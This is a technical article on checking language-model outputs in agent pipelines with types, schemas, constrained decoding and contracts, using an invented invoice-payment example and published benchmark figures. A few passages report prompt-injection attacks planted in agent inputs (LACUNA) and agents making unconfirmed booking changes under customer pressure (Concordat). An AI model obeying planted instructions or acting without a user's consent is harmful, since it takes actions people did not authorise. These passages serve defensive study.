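# Checking language-model outputs in agent pipelines: contracts, types and the meaning of pass and fail

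## Language-model steps, types and contracts: the background

An agent pipeline is a program that leaves part of its work to a language model. The rest is ordinary code that opens files, queries databases, sends messages or moves money. The pipeline usually checks the model's replies before this code uses them, because the same request can produce different replies, and some of them are wrong. A type check tests the form of a reply, for example whether a date field contains a date. A contract also sets conditions on the reply's content, its source and what the program may do with it. How much we can conclude from a pass depends on what the conditions cover and how well the program can test them.

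### What a program does with a reply

A step is one place in a pipeline where the program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a place an "LLM call site". The study found 496 of them in 40 popular open-source agents and traced where each reply went in the code.

Programs often use a model's reply as data. In TradingAgents, a system for financial trading, prices in the model's text become fields of a trade. A reply can also decide which part of the program runs next. STORM, a research agent, has a model screen the topics that users submit. The prompt allows only two answers, "Yes." and "No.", but the code turns a topic down only when the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" lets the topic through. Other systems execute the reply. Khoj, a personal assistant, runs Python code that the model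 has written.

One reply may carry several results, so Weng and colleagues split the replies into 917 separate outputs. Of these, 401 influence which branch the program takes and 66 run as code. Thirty do both, so in total 437 outputs (48%) can determine what the program does. Across all outputs, 71% go only to the program or to other models, and no user sees them before they take effect.

A small invented case will serve as the running example. A company receives invoices as documents. A step reads each one and returns four fields, and a payment step, which is ordinary code, transfers the money. The schema, a machine-readable description of the form that the reply must have, is short:

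| Field | Type in the schema | Correct value for a sample invoice |
|---|---|---|
| vendor | text, not empty | Harrow Paper Ltd |
| amount | number greater than 0 | 1248.00 |
| currency | GBP, EUR or USD | GBP |
| due_date | date, year first | 2026-12-02 |

The sample invoice has line items of 1,000.00 for paper, 40.00 for delivery and 208.00 for tax. Its issue date is 02/11/2026 and its due date is 02/12/2026, both written day first. A reply that gave the amount as 1284.00 or the due date as 12 February would be wrong but would still fit the schema.

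### Why the same invoice can give different replies

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each next token it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the programmer can usually set. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the customer's order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. More than a third of runs therefore start with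 something other than looking up the order. Temperature 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and temperature 2 lowers it to 0.453.

Each token is added to the input for the next one, so one different draw can change everything after it. On the sample invoice, the model has to continue the due date after "2026-". If "12" and "02" have similar scores, some runs will give 2 December and others 12 February.

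The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a programmer who fixes its starting value (the seed) gets the same reply again if everything else stays the same. At temperature zero, the software makes no random draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Even so, replies to the same prompt still vary on most servers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and its fastest routines add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The scores for one user's request therefore vary in their last digits with how busy the server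 is. Repeating one matrix multiplication on a graphics chip gives exactly the same bits every time, which contradicts the common belief that the cause is the unpredictable timing of parallel processors.

The article's main experiment sent the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the model used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

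Last-digit differences change the top token only where two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top tokens when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the gap between the two best scores was under 0.05. In one setup the effect was absent for texts of 512 tokens but present at 384 for some batch sizes, so a team that tests at only one length may wrongly conclude that its system is deterministic.

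In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often server load changes a model's final answer. They ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, always choosing the most likely token. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text of the solution changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the changes could not be seen from the average alone. Serving software has deterministic modes, but in these tests they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The paper's own method, also called Detent, reduces this to 1.04 to 1.17 times.

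*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises builders to decide whether a system needs identical text or only a stable outcome. The invoice step needs only a stable outcome. Its reply is short, so most invoices will probably get the same reply every time. Replies will tend to vary for invoices on which the model was close to undecided, like the one with the ambiguous date.

A third cause is that the model itself changes. Most pipelines call a model over the internet at an endpoint, an address where a provider serves it. The provider can update the model or its servers without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at the 19 that belonged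 to OpenAI. They could not confirm the changes with the providers, because those that replied would not share details. For *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The evidence is firmer for one of these, where the provider's public changelog recorded a redirect from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Changes can also be accidental. The same paper describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak degraded 16% of requests to one Claude model.

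Sampling and batching make the replies vary, but the distribution of replies stays the same. An update can change that distribution, so an error rate the company measured in October may no longer hold in December.

### From Hoare's triple to a contract for a model

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed a way to state exactly what a piece of code must achieve. Programmers now write such a statement as {P} C {Q}, where C is a command, P is its precondition and Q is its postcondition. The triple means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

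A programmer can prove such a triple from the text of C alone. For example, the command in {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} adds one to x. Hoare's rule for assignment substitutes x + 1 for x in the postcondition, which gives x + 1 ≥ 1. The precondition x ≥ 0 implies this for every x, so the triple holds on every run. If {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} both hold, then {P} A; B {R} also holds, so a programmer can prove a triple for a whole program by proving triples for its parts.

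Bertrand Meyer's design by contract, described in a 1992 article, used this to divide responsibility within a program. The caller of a routine must make sure that the precondition holds, and the routine must then deliver the postcondition. Each can rely on the other without testing everything again. A failed condition also shows where the bug is, which is in the caller if the precondition is false and in the routine if the postcondition is false.

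A model cannot guarantee its postcondition as a routine can. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can derive from them that the amount will be right. Tests only sample that behaviour, which varies and which text planted in an invoice may steer. As Weng and colleagues put it, the postcondition of a model call never holds by construction. The program can therefore rely on the postcondition only where it checks it.

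They grade conditions by what it takes to break them. A *prompt-only* condition is an instruction to the model, and it fails whenever the model makes a mistake or planted text overrides the instruction. A *code-checked* condition fails only if the check has a bug. A *capability-bound* condition cannot fail, because the step has no means of violating it. In the example, a line in the prompt asking for the amount exactly as printed may make wrong amounts rarer, but the payment step cannot rely on it. The condition that the model never makes a transfer itself is capability-bound if the model has no access to the bank connection.

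The contract for the invoice step has five conditions, all of which must hold before the payment step uses the reply:

1. The amount appears in the document.
2. The amount equals the sum of the line items.
3. The vendor is on the company's approved list.
4. The due date is not before the issue date.
5. The currency matches the document.

These five conditions are all postconditions. A fuller contract would also have preconditions, such as that the file is an invoice and that the company has not already paid it. The reply with 1284.00 breaks the first two conditions, and the reply with 12 February breaks the fourth, since the company received an invoice issued in November. Checking any of the five requires more than the reply. Checking the third requires the vendor list. A programmer could copy that list into the schema as the allowed values of the vendor field, just as the schema already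 lists three currencies, but would have to update the copy whenever the list changes. Checking the other four requires the document, so a fixed schema for all invoices cannot express them, even if the provider enforces it while the model writes (constrained decoding).

Since the model may or may not meet the contract on a given run, Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, attaches a success probability to Hoare's triple. The estimate comes from running the step $N$ times:

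$$P_{\text{succ}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{all conditions pass on run } t]$$

The bracket equals 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. This estimates the step's satisfaction rate, the probability that its output meets the contract, but only to the extent that the checks are correct.

### Three ways to count a check's mistakes

A condition is distinct from the check that tests it, and the check can give the wrong result. The check for the first condition might search the invoice for "1248.00", which would reject the correct reply because the amount appears there as "1,248.00". The check for the fifth might be a second language model, called a judge, that looks at the document and can misread a currency sign. The contract also allows some wrong replies. A due date of 20 December satisfies all five conditions, although the invoice is due on the 2nd.

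It therefore helps to count the contract's verdicts against the truth. Suppose the company runs 1,000 invoices through the step and an accountant then compares every reply with its document. A reply is good if all four fields are right, and bad otherwise. The counts here are invented:

| | Contract passes | Contract fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Bad replies | 10 | 40 | 50 |
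| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The *catch rate* is the share of bad replies that the contract rejects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Some papers call it soundness. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of good replies that the contract rejects, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Some papers call one minus this rate completeness. The *accepted-error rate* is the share of passed replies that are bad, here 10 of the 941 in the table's first column, or about 1.1%.

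For the payment step the accepted-error rate matters most, because it gives the share of payments that go out wrong. It is also the one that the check does not settle by itself. Write $b$ for the share of replies that are bad before any checking, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-rejection rate. Then

$$\text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the company switches to a cheaper model that gets 300 of 1,000 invoices wrong, while the contract still catches 80% of bad replies and rejects 2% of good ones. The contract then accepts 60 bad replies and 686 good ones, and the accepted-error rate rises from 1.1% to 8%. The company can therefore learn little about its own payments from a catch rate in someone else's test unless it also knows how often its own step is wrong.

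False rejections also waste work. In the table, 19 of the 59 rejected replies were good, so if a clerk looks at every rejected invoice, about a third of that work goes into replies that needed no correction.

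## What a type check settles and what a contract adds

A program can enforce a schema after the model replies, by testing the text and asking again if it fails, or while the model is writing, by blocking every token that would break the schema. Both methods control the form of the reply, but neither checks the reply against the invoice. This is the main argument for contracts, although types can also do some things that a contract on the reply cannot.

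### Testing the finished reply

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) describes a programming language for agents with this test built in. The programmer declares a record, such as an invoice with four fields, and the compiler turns the declaration into a JSON Schema, a widely used format for describing records. When the program runs, the software sends the schema with the prompt, parses the reply and checks it against the schema. If the reply fits, the program receives it as a typed value. Otherwise the software sends the validation error to the model and asks again, up to three times by default. If the reply still doesn't fit, the software raises an error that the program can handle.

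Kizito proves that if such a call completes without an error, every field has its declared type. This holds because the program never receives a reply that the validator rejected. How useful this guarantee is depends on the schema. Turn's schemas distinguish numbers, text, true-or-false values and lists, but not ranges or dates, so an amount of −5 and a due date of "soon" would pass. The schema in the running example rejects both. Kizito notes that the quality of a conforming reply can still vary, so Turn also reports a confidence score. The score comes from the model's token probabilities if the provider supplies them, and is always 0.5 otherwise.

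Asking a model again works much better when the error message includes what was wrong. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) compared agents that received a generic error with agents that received a diagnosis of the rule they had broken. The diagnosis raised the success rate by 43 to 87 percentage points, depending on the model. The rules required domain knowledge, so the technique can work for contract conditions as well as types.

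### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

In constrained decoding, the software works out before each token which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, and sets the probability of all others to zero. The list of allowed tokens is the token mask. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule. The mask allows an ordinary token if some continuation after it would complete a valid reply. It allows the token that ends the reply only if the text so far is already valid.

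Searching through continuations at every step would be slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common shortcut. The software converts the schema into a text pattern, and the pattern into a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. It computes the allowed tokens for each state in advance, so it only has to look up the current state's list while the model writes.

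Suppose the invoice step has written the due date as far as "2026-". The schema requires a two-digit month from 01 to 12 next. The probabilities here are invented, and for simplicity only four tokens have any:

| Next token | Probability from the model | Does the mask allow it? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | yes | 0.556 |
| 02 | 0.40 | yes | 0.444 |
| Dec | 0.08 | no | 0 |
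| 13 | 0.02 | no | 0 |

If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $V$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in V, \qquad q(v) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.90, so masking the others raises the probability of the correct month from 0.50 to 0.50/0.90, or 0.556. The mask prevents malformed dates, but it also makes a well-formed wrong date slightly more likely, because the probability of the wrong month rises from 0.40 to 0.444.

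The guarantee applies only to replies that the model finishes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* that a length limit can cut a reply off early. A program that uses constrained decoding still has to check that the reply ended normally.

Masks can also change what the model does. Some models call a tool by writing a special tag, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) observes that a JSON mask prevents them from writing it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points to field names as a subtler influence. The model writes each field's name before its value, so it predicts the value partly from the name. Renaming "due_date" to "date" could therefore change the answer, although both schemas accept the same dates.

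### The argument for contracts

A type check cannot decide whether a reply is right. It computes its verdict from the reply alone, so identical replies always get the same verdict. But whether a reply is right depends on things outside it, such as the invoice, the list of approved vendors and the payments the company has already made.

Let $T(y)$ be the verdict of a type check on reply $y$, and let $R(x, y)$ be whether $y$ is right in situation $x$, which includes the input, the sources and the state of the system. Suppose Harrow Paper sends a second invoice that differs from the sample only in its total, which is 1,284.00. A reply with 1284.00 is right for the second invoice, so $R(x_2, y)$ is true, and wrong for the first, so $R(x_1, y)$ is false. But $T(y)$ is the same for both. If the check passes the reply, its verdict is wrong for the first invoice, and if it rejects the reply, its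 verdict is wrong for the second. Adding detail to the schema does not help, because the verdict would still depend only on $y$.

A type check can safely reject only replies that would be wrong in every situation, such as an amount of −5. It has to accept any reply that would be right in some situation, or it will reject good replies. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit for constrained decoding, where a valid database query can still be semantically wrong and a record that fits its schema can still be false.

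A check that reads the invoice can pass 1284.00 in one case and reject it in the other, so a contract can do better than a type check. Whether a particular contract does so depends on its conditions. In the running example, a due date of 20 December met all five. This argument also doesn't establish how often models write well-formed but wrong replies, which has to be measured.

### Four hard cases

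Suppose an invoice has no due date, but the schema requires one. Under constrained decoding, the mask prevents the model from ending its reply until it includes a date, so the model has to invent one, perhaps by adding thirty days to the issue date. The programmer can change the schema to accept an empty value, which lets the model omit the date, but the type check will then accept either an empty value or an invented date for any invoice. A contract can require the model to quote the words that state the due date, and ordinary code can test whether the quote appears in the invoice and matches the field. This catches a date that appears nowhere in the invoice, but it can still accept the issue date entered as the due date.

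A contract helps less when the model picks a valid label that is wrong. Suppose the step also assigns each invoice to stationery, software or travel, and the model assigns the paper invoice to travel. The invoice does not state its category, so checking the label means classifying the invoice again. The company could write conditions that rule out some wrong labels, such as that Harrow Paper never supplies travel, or it could ask a judge, which may make the same mistake.

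A database query can parse and still answer the wrong question. Suppose a manager asks how much the company owes Harrow Paper, and the model writes a query that adds up all of Harrow's invoices, including those already paid. Every table and column in the query exists, so checking their names would not catch the mistake. A contract could require the query to filter for the vendor's unpaid invoices, but only if the programmer anticipated this kind of question and knew that "owes" means unpaid.

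Checking the names in a query can still help a lot. When Zhang and colleagues built masks from the column names in the actual database, the share of their test queries that returned the expected result rose from 76% to 100%. Invalid names apparently caused all of those failures. The masks would not have stopped the query about Harrow Paper, because they guarantee only that the names exist. Whether a program computes the intended result is undecidable in general, so a contract can test only particular properties of the program.

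The last case is an identifier that exists but was not among the options given to the model. Suppose a program lists Harrow's three open invoices and asks the model which of them a bank transfer settles. The model answers INV-2093, which is a real invoice from another vendor. The answer has the right form, and a search of the company's database would find it. A contract can require the answer to be one of the three numbers in the request, which takes one line of code to test. The model may still choose the wrong one.

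### Types that depend on the input

The programmer could also handle that last case with a type, by building a new schema for each request that allows only the three invoice numbers. Zhang and colleagues go further and rebuild the constraint while the model is writing. In one example, a small model wrote code for a graphics chip and had to name a buffer, a block of memory that the code had already declared. A grammar that accepted any name allowed 32,451 first tokens, and the model named a buffer that did not exist. When the software rebuilt the grammar from the declarations so far, it allowed only the names of declared buffers. The same method can exclude a column that exists in the database but not in the table being queried.

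They also prove that no finite set of grammars prepared in advance can achieve this. Programs can declare infinitely many different sets of names, so at least two sets would have to share a list of allowed names. That list would either permit an undeclared name or block a declared one. Rebuilding the grammar reduced throughput by 10.6% to 17.8% compared with XGrammar, a standard engine for constrained decoding.

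Some type systems can express far more than a list of names. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of an integer between 0 and 255. A dependent type can mention other values, including the input. With both, the second condition of the invoice contract becomes a type:

$$\{\, a : \text{number} \mid a = \text{sum of the line items in } d \,\}$$

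Here $a$ is the amount and $d$ is the invoice. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to state preconditions and postconditions for each stage of an agent's work in terms of the actual data the stage receives and produces. If types can express these conditions, a type check can use more than the reply.

The objection is correct about what types can express. The difference is in how the condition is checked. For ordinary code, the compiler can often prove the condition before the program runs by analysing the code that computes the value. It cannot do this for a model's reply, so the program has to test the condition each time a reply arrives.

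*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) makes this explicit in a small formal language for agents. Every model call has the type "text in, text out", and a separate construct, called a guard, tests a condition on the result while the agent runs. Liu proves that a well-typed agent that finishes either produces a value of the declared type or stops at a failed guard. A guard whose condition refers to the invoice functions as a contract check. The argument therefore depends on the distinction between checks that use only the reply and checks that also use the input or the state of the system, whatever the notation.

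Writing the condition as part of the program still has the advantage that a verifier can rely on it. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each model call, and the postcondition may mention the input. The software samples replies and returns one only if it passes. If none passes, it uses fallback code that a verifier has already proved correct. Every returned value therefore meets the postcondition, so the verifier can prove properties of the whole program for all valid inputs, whatever the model does. Hoare's triples allow the same kind of step-by-step proof for ordinary code.

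The proof covers only the stated conditions, and it assumes the user-supplied checkers are correct. In a test with airline customers, the agent never violated its formal constraints but completed only 52.6% of the tasks.

### What types can check before anything runs

A postcondition on a reply can be checked only after the model replies, but types can find faults in the surrounding program earlier. Liu wrote a tool that reads an agent's configuration file and reports structural errors without running the agent. For example, it can find a loop limited to zero steps, which would return its input unchanged. When Liu planted 42 faults in working configurations, the tool found all of them and raised no false alarms on the ten originals.

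On 835 real configurations from GitHub, the tool reported at least one error in 94.1%. Many of these reports were false alarms, because the agents kept the missing settings in their Python code. Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand and found that 27 were real, a precision of 54%. When the tool also read the Python code, precision rose to 96% on the same 50 and 100% on a larger sample of 175. The 100% figure is less certain because, for agents built with CrewAI, the most common framework, Liu relied on general knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each file.

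*Lean4Agent* (2026) used dependent types to check whether the stages of an agent's plan fit together, given stated assumptions about each stage. On software engineering and paper-reading tasks with five models, plans that passed outperformed plans that failed by an average of 11.94%.

Types can also stop bad code that the model itself writes. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model acts by writing pieces of Scala code, and the compiler checks each whole piece before any of it runs. In one example, an account has a balance of 100, and the model's code subtracts 50 and then returns text where the program expects a number. An interpreter that finds errors only as it reaches them would already have changed the balance. LACUNA rejects the whole piece, so the balance stays at 100, and the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the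 pieces of code that one model wrote for research questions and 22.4% of those it wrote for retail customer service.

The compiler can also limit which files, network connections and tools the code may use. Zhao and colleagues tested this with attacks that hid instructions in the material the agent read. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 with o4-mini.

This protection came with a lower success rate. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, while an ordinary agent with the same model solved 90.0%. The paper describes the two as "on par", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 percentage points. It is more direct about the method's limits in a passage headed "Well-typed is not correct", which explains that code that compiles can still use the wrong tool or return a plausible wrong value. In the invoice example, the compiler could stop the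 reading step from making any payment, but it could not stop the payment step, which has permission to pay, from paying 1,284.00.

Type systems can also restrict the order of actions. With *typestate*, the operations a program may perform on an object depend on the object's current state, so the program cannot, for example, read from a file it has closed. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) applies this idea to agents. An airline agent starts in a state where it can only look things up or hand the customer to a human. The software offers it the tools for changing a booking only when the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

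Sikaroudi compared this agent with a standard one, which could use every tool at any time and had a written rule to get an explicit yes before any change. Simulated customers answered the first request for confirmation by telling the agent to just do it and stop asking, and said yes only if it asked again. The standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with the older gpt-4.1. The Concordat agent made none. When the customers were cooperative, the standard agent running on Haiku also followed the rule.

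The Concordat agent's zero violations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same keyword test determined both when to withhold the tools and what counted as a violation. A reply such as "yes, but not that one" would count as consent in both cases. The standard agent's violations are better evidence, since Sikaroudi read the messages before 49 of the unconfirmed changes and found only two that could count as consent. Withholding the tools had no clear effect on how many tasks the agents completed. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 of 128 tasks and the standard agent completed 112. With gpt-4.1, they completed 22 and 20 of 50. Neither difference was statistically significant.

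Although the idea comes from type systems, a type check on each tool call would not have prevented these violations, because a request to cancel a booking has the same form whether or not the customer has agreed. Concordat tests a precondition that depends on the conversation so far, so its result also supports the use of contracts. Its first run with Haiku also shows why a contract may need conditions on more than the outcome. The standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave it full marks on 8 of them because the bookings ended up as expected.

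### Contracts that check only form

A contract can check little more than a schema does. *DATUM* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's reasoning about maps. Language models translate the question and the reasoning into formal statements, and five contracts then screen the translation. The translation must fit a schema, quote the exact words of the original, give numbers that match those words, use only operations that the system supports, and name places that are in the system's records. "Contracts check form, not meaning", Wang writes, and reports a case in which an invented place name passed the contracts.

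Three of these contracts compare the translation with something outside it, either the original text or the records of places. Judging a reply therefore requires access to the source, but access alone is not enough. The contract on numbers establishes only that the same digits appear in the original and the translation. The first condition of the invoice contract has the same weakness. It would accept an amount of 208.00 because the invoice gives that figure for tax. The second condition rejects that amount because the line items add up to 1,248.00.

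DATUM, too, finds wrong answers mainly by recomputing them. After the contract checks, a program with fixed rules calculates distances and directions from the map data. In one case, the model's answer put the nearest fast food restaurant 3.647 km away. The program calculated 3.45 km and accepted the answer because the difference was within the task's tolerance. Wang tested DATUM on a model's answers to 585 map questions. It gave a verdict on 87% of them and none on the rest, for example because the data lacked the necessary facts. It detected wrong conclusions with an F1 score of 0.95, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. Other methods, including language models acting as judges, scored between 0.44 and 0.81.

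Recomputing an answer requires an unambiguous question. One test question asked for the direction of the Little Mermaid statue from Copenhagen's central station, with north, south, east and west as the options. The statue lies at a compass bearing of 44.0°, just inside the northern quarter, so the answer is north by that measure. But the difference in longitude is larger in degrees than the difference in latitude, so the answer is east if one compares coordinates instead. DATUM reported that "north" was right on only one of the two readings. It detects only ambiguities that someone has listed in advance.

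## How often output has the right form and the wrong content

Language models can follow a schema almost every time and still fill it with wrong values. In studies that score form and content separately, where nearly every reply had the right form, the share that also had the right content ranged from 2% to 92%. Differences in tasks and models explain much of that range. So do differences in scoring, because each study needs its own rule for what counts as wrong.

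### Copying values out of documents

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the invoice step. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and required a JSON record in return. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 recorded meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as finished transcripts, so errors in processing images or audio cannot explain their mistakes. The table gives the model with the most correct values for each kind of source. The averages give more weight to records with complex schemas.

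| Source | Best model | Replies that fit the schema | Values exactly right | Values right, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meetings | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

A reply that breaks the schema scores zero on every value, but this explains little of the gap. If we count only the replies that fit, the 23.7% for meetings rises to about 28%. GPT-5.4 fitted the schema on 99.97% of the text records but got only 48.6% of them exactly right. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". No schema would reject this value because it is plausible, like an amount of 1284.00 on the sample invoice.

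The exact-match score makes the models look worse than they are. It counts "United States" as wrong if the reference answer is "American", and it counts correct list items as wrong if they come in a different order. One of the published schemas has a free-text field called "reasoning", which two correct replies would rarely word identically. The partial-credit score gives wrong answers too much credit because it counts shared words. By its formula, the wrong age range "25 to 35" would earn 0.57 out of 1. The team also estimates that roughly 3% of the text records have mistakes in their reference answers.

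In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 emails such as support requests and equipment loans. GPT-4o had written the emails from finished records, and the researchers had checked them by hand. With the schema and an example in the prompt, GPT-4o got every field right in about 52% of the emails. It never left out a field, and 96.4% of its 473 faulty replies contained at least one wrong value.

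The field score gives full credit to text that differs from the reference by up to a tenth, so an account number with one wrong digit in ten counts as correct. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on this measure even though nearly half of its replies contained an error. The share of replies with no error is more useful for a step that pays invoices.

### Deciding whether to accept an order

A wrong value does more damage when the program acts on it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tests models that turn a customer's words into a restaurant order. The model has to list the items in a format set by a schema and decide whether to accept the order, ask a question or reject it for safety. The 300 test orders fall into ten categories, including allergies and dishes that are not on the menu. Li ran four open models on them twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing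 it. The table shows the results with enforcement.

| Model | Replies that fit the schema | Fully correct | Unsafe acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |

An unsafe acceptance is an order that the model accepts although the restaurant should not make it, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. All of these errors fell in five of the ten categories, which hold 150 of the 300 orders. Gemma made this mistake on 125 of the 150 orders where it could, or 83%.

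Li wrote the expected result for every order by hand and used code to compare it with the model's reply. A reply is fully correct only if the decision, every item and every stated allergy or diet match. This rule treats harmless and dangerous mistakes alike. A reply fails if it leaves out a default size, or if it rejects an order when the model should have asked a question. GPT-OSS's 18.7% failure rate is therefore compatible with zero unsafe acceptances. The model did worst on dietary conflicts, such as a request for a vegan option followed by a burger with extra cheese, and got 37% of them fully correct.

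The code can also be too lenient, because it detects only conflicts that Li wrote into the menu data and the expected results. The orders are variations on templates, with seven menu items and no follow-up conversation. Li warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant.

### Counting well-formed wrong replies

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gives this kind of failure a measure. The *wrong-valid-schema rate* is the share of all replies that fit the schema but fail the check on content. It differs from the accepted-error rate, which divides by the passing replies only. If $v$ is the share of replies that fit the schema and $w$ is the wrong-valid-schema rate, a program whose only check is the schema has

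$$\text{accepted-error rate} = \frac{w}{v}$$

The difference matters in Ray's main experiment, which gave 1,000 small problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks to three models with under 2 billion parameters. In a second experiment, one of these models turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Experiment | Schema | Fit the schema | Wrong-valid-schema rate | Accepted-error rate |
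|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small problems | in the prompt only | 61.5% | 49.5% | 80% |
| Small problems | enforced | 100% | 88.9% | 89% |
| Calendar entries | in the prompt only | 100% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Calendar entries | enforced | 100% | 52.0% | 52% |

On the small problems, enforcement raised the wrong-valid-schema rate by 39 points but the accepted-error rate by about 9. Most of the additional well-formed wrong replies replaced malformed ones, which the program would have rejected. A rejected reply leads to another call or goes to a clerk, while an accepted wrong reply goes on to the next step, so enforcement still makes the results worse for a program that checks nothing else.

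Ray generated the tasks with known answers, so code could score them without human judgement. The calendar checker compares the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. It doesn't check the title, although the schema requires one, so an otherwise correct entry with a nonsensical title would pass.

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) show in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* how much the rate depends on the task. They ran GPT-4o-mini three times on each of 300 business tasks in each of six Python setups, which gave 5,400 results. Five setups used agent frameworks, and one used the provider's software library (SDK) directly. Code scored each result from 0 to 1 and flagged any valid reply below 0.99. The last two columns are calculated from their totals, assuming invalid replies scored zero.

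| Task | Valid replies | Flagged | Share of valid replies flagged | Mean score of valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 of 1,800 | 642 | 54% | 0.91 |
| Writing database queries | 600 of 900 | 94 | 16% | 0.84 |
| Summarising reports | 737 of 900 | 9 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Answering policy questions | 609 of 900 | 370 | 61% | 0.98 |
| Routing support requests | 551 of 900 | 175 | 32% | 0.93 |

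Policy answers had the highest share of flags, but their mean score of 0.98 implies that most flagged answers fell only slightly short. Queries had far fewer flags but a lower mean score, because a query that returned the wrong rows scored zero. The summary score mainly checks whether the expected facts appear and certain forbidden terms do not, so it could miss an invented claim that uses none of those terms. No person had reviewed the flags, which Shapiro and colleagues call candidate errors.

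The paper's comparison of the frameworks is less reliable. PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy produced valid replies at least 99.8% of the time, while the plain SDK and Agno did so 38.8% of the time and CrewAI 32.8%. The paper attributes this to how each setup passes the schema to the model. But on three of the five tasks, the plain SDK was valid exactly 33.3% of the time, as it would be if one repetition worked and two failed. In a separate test with 25 cases, the plain SDK was valid every time. The paper does not explain the difference.

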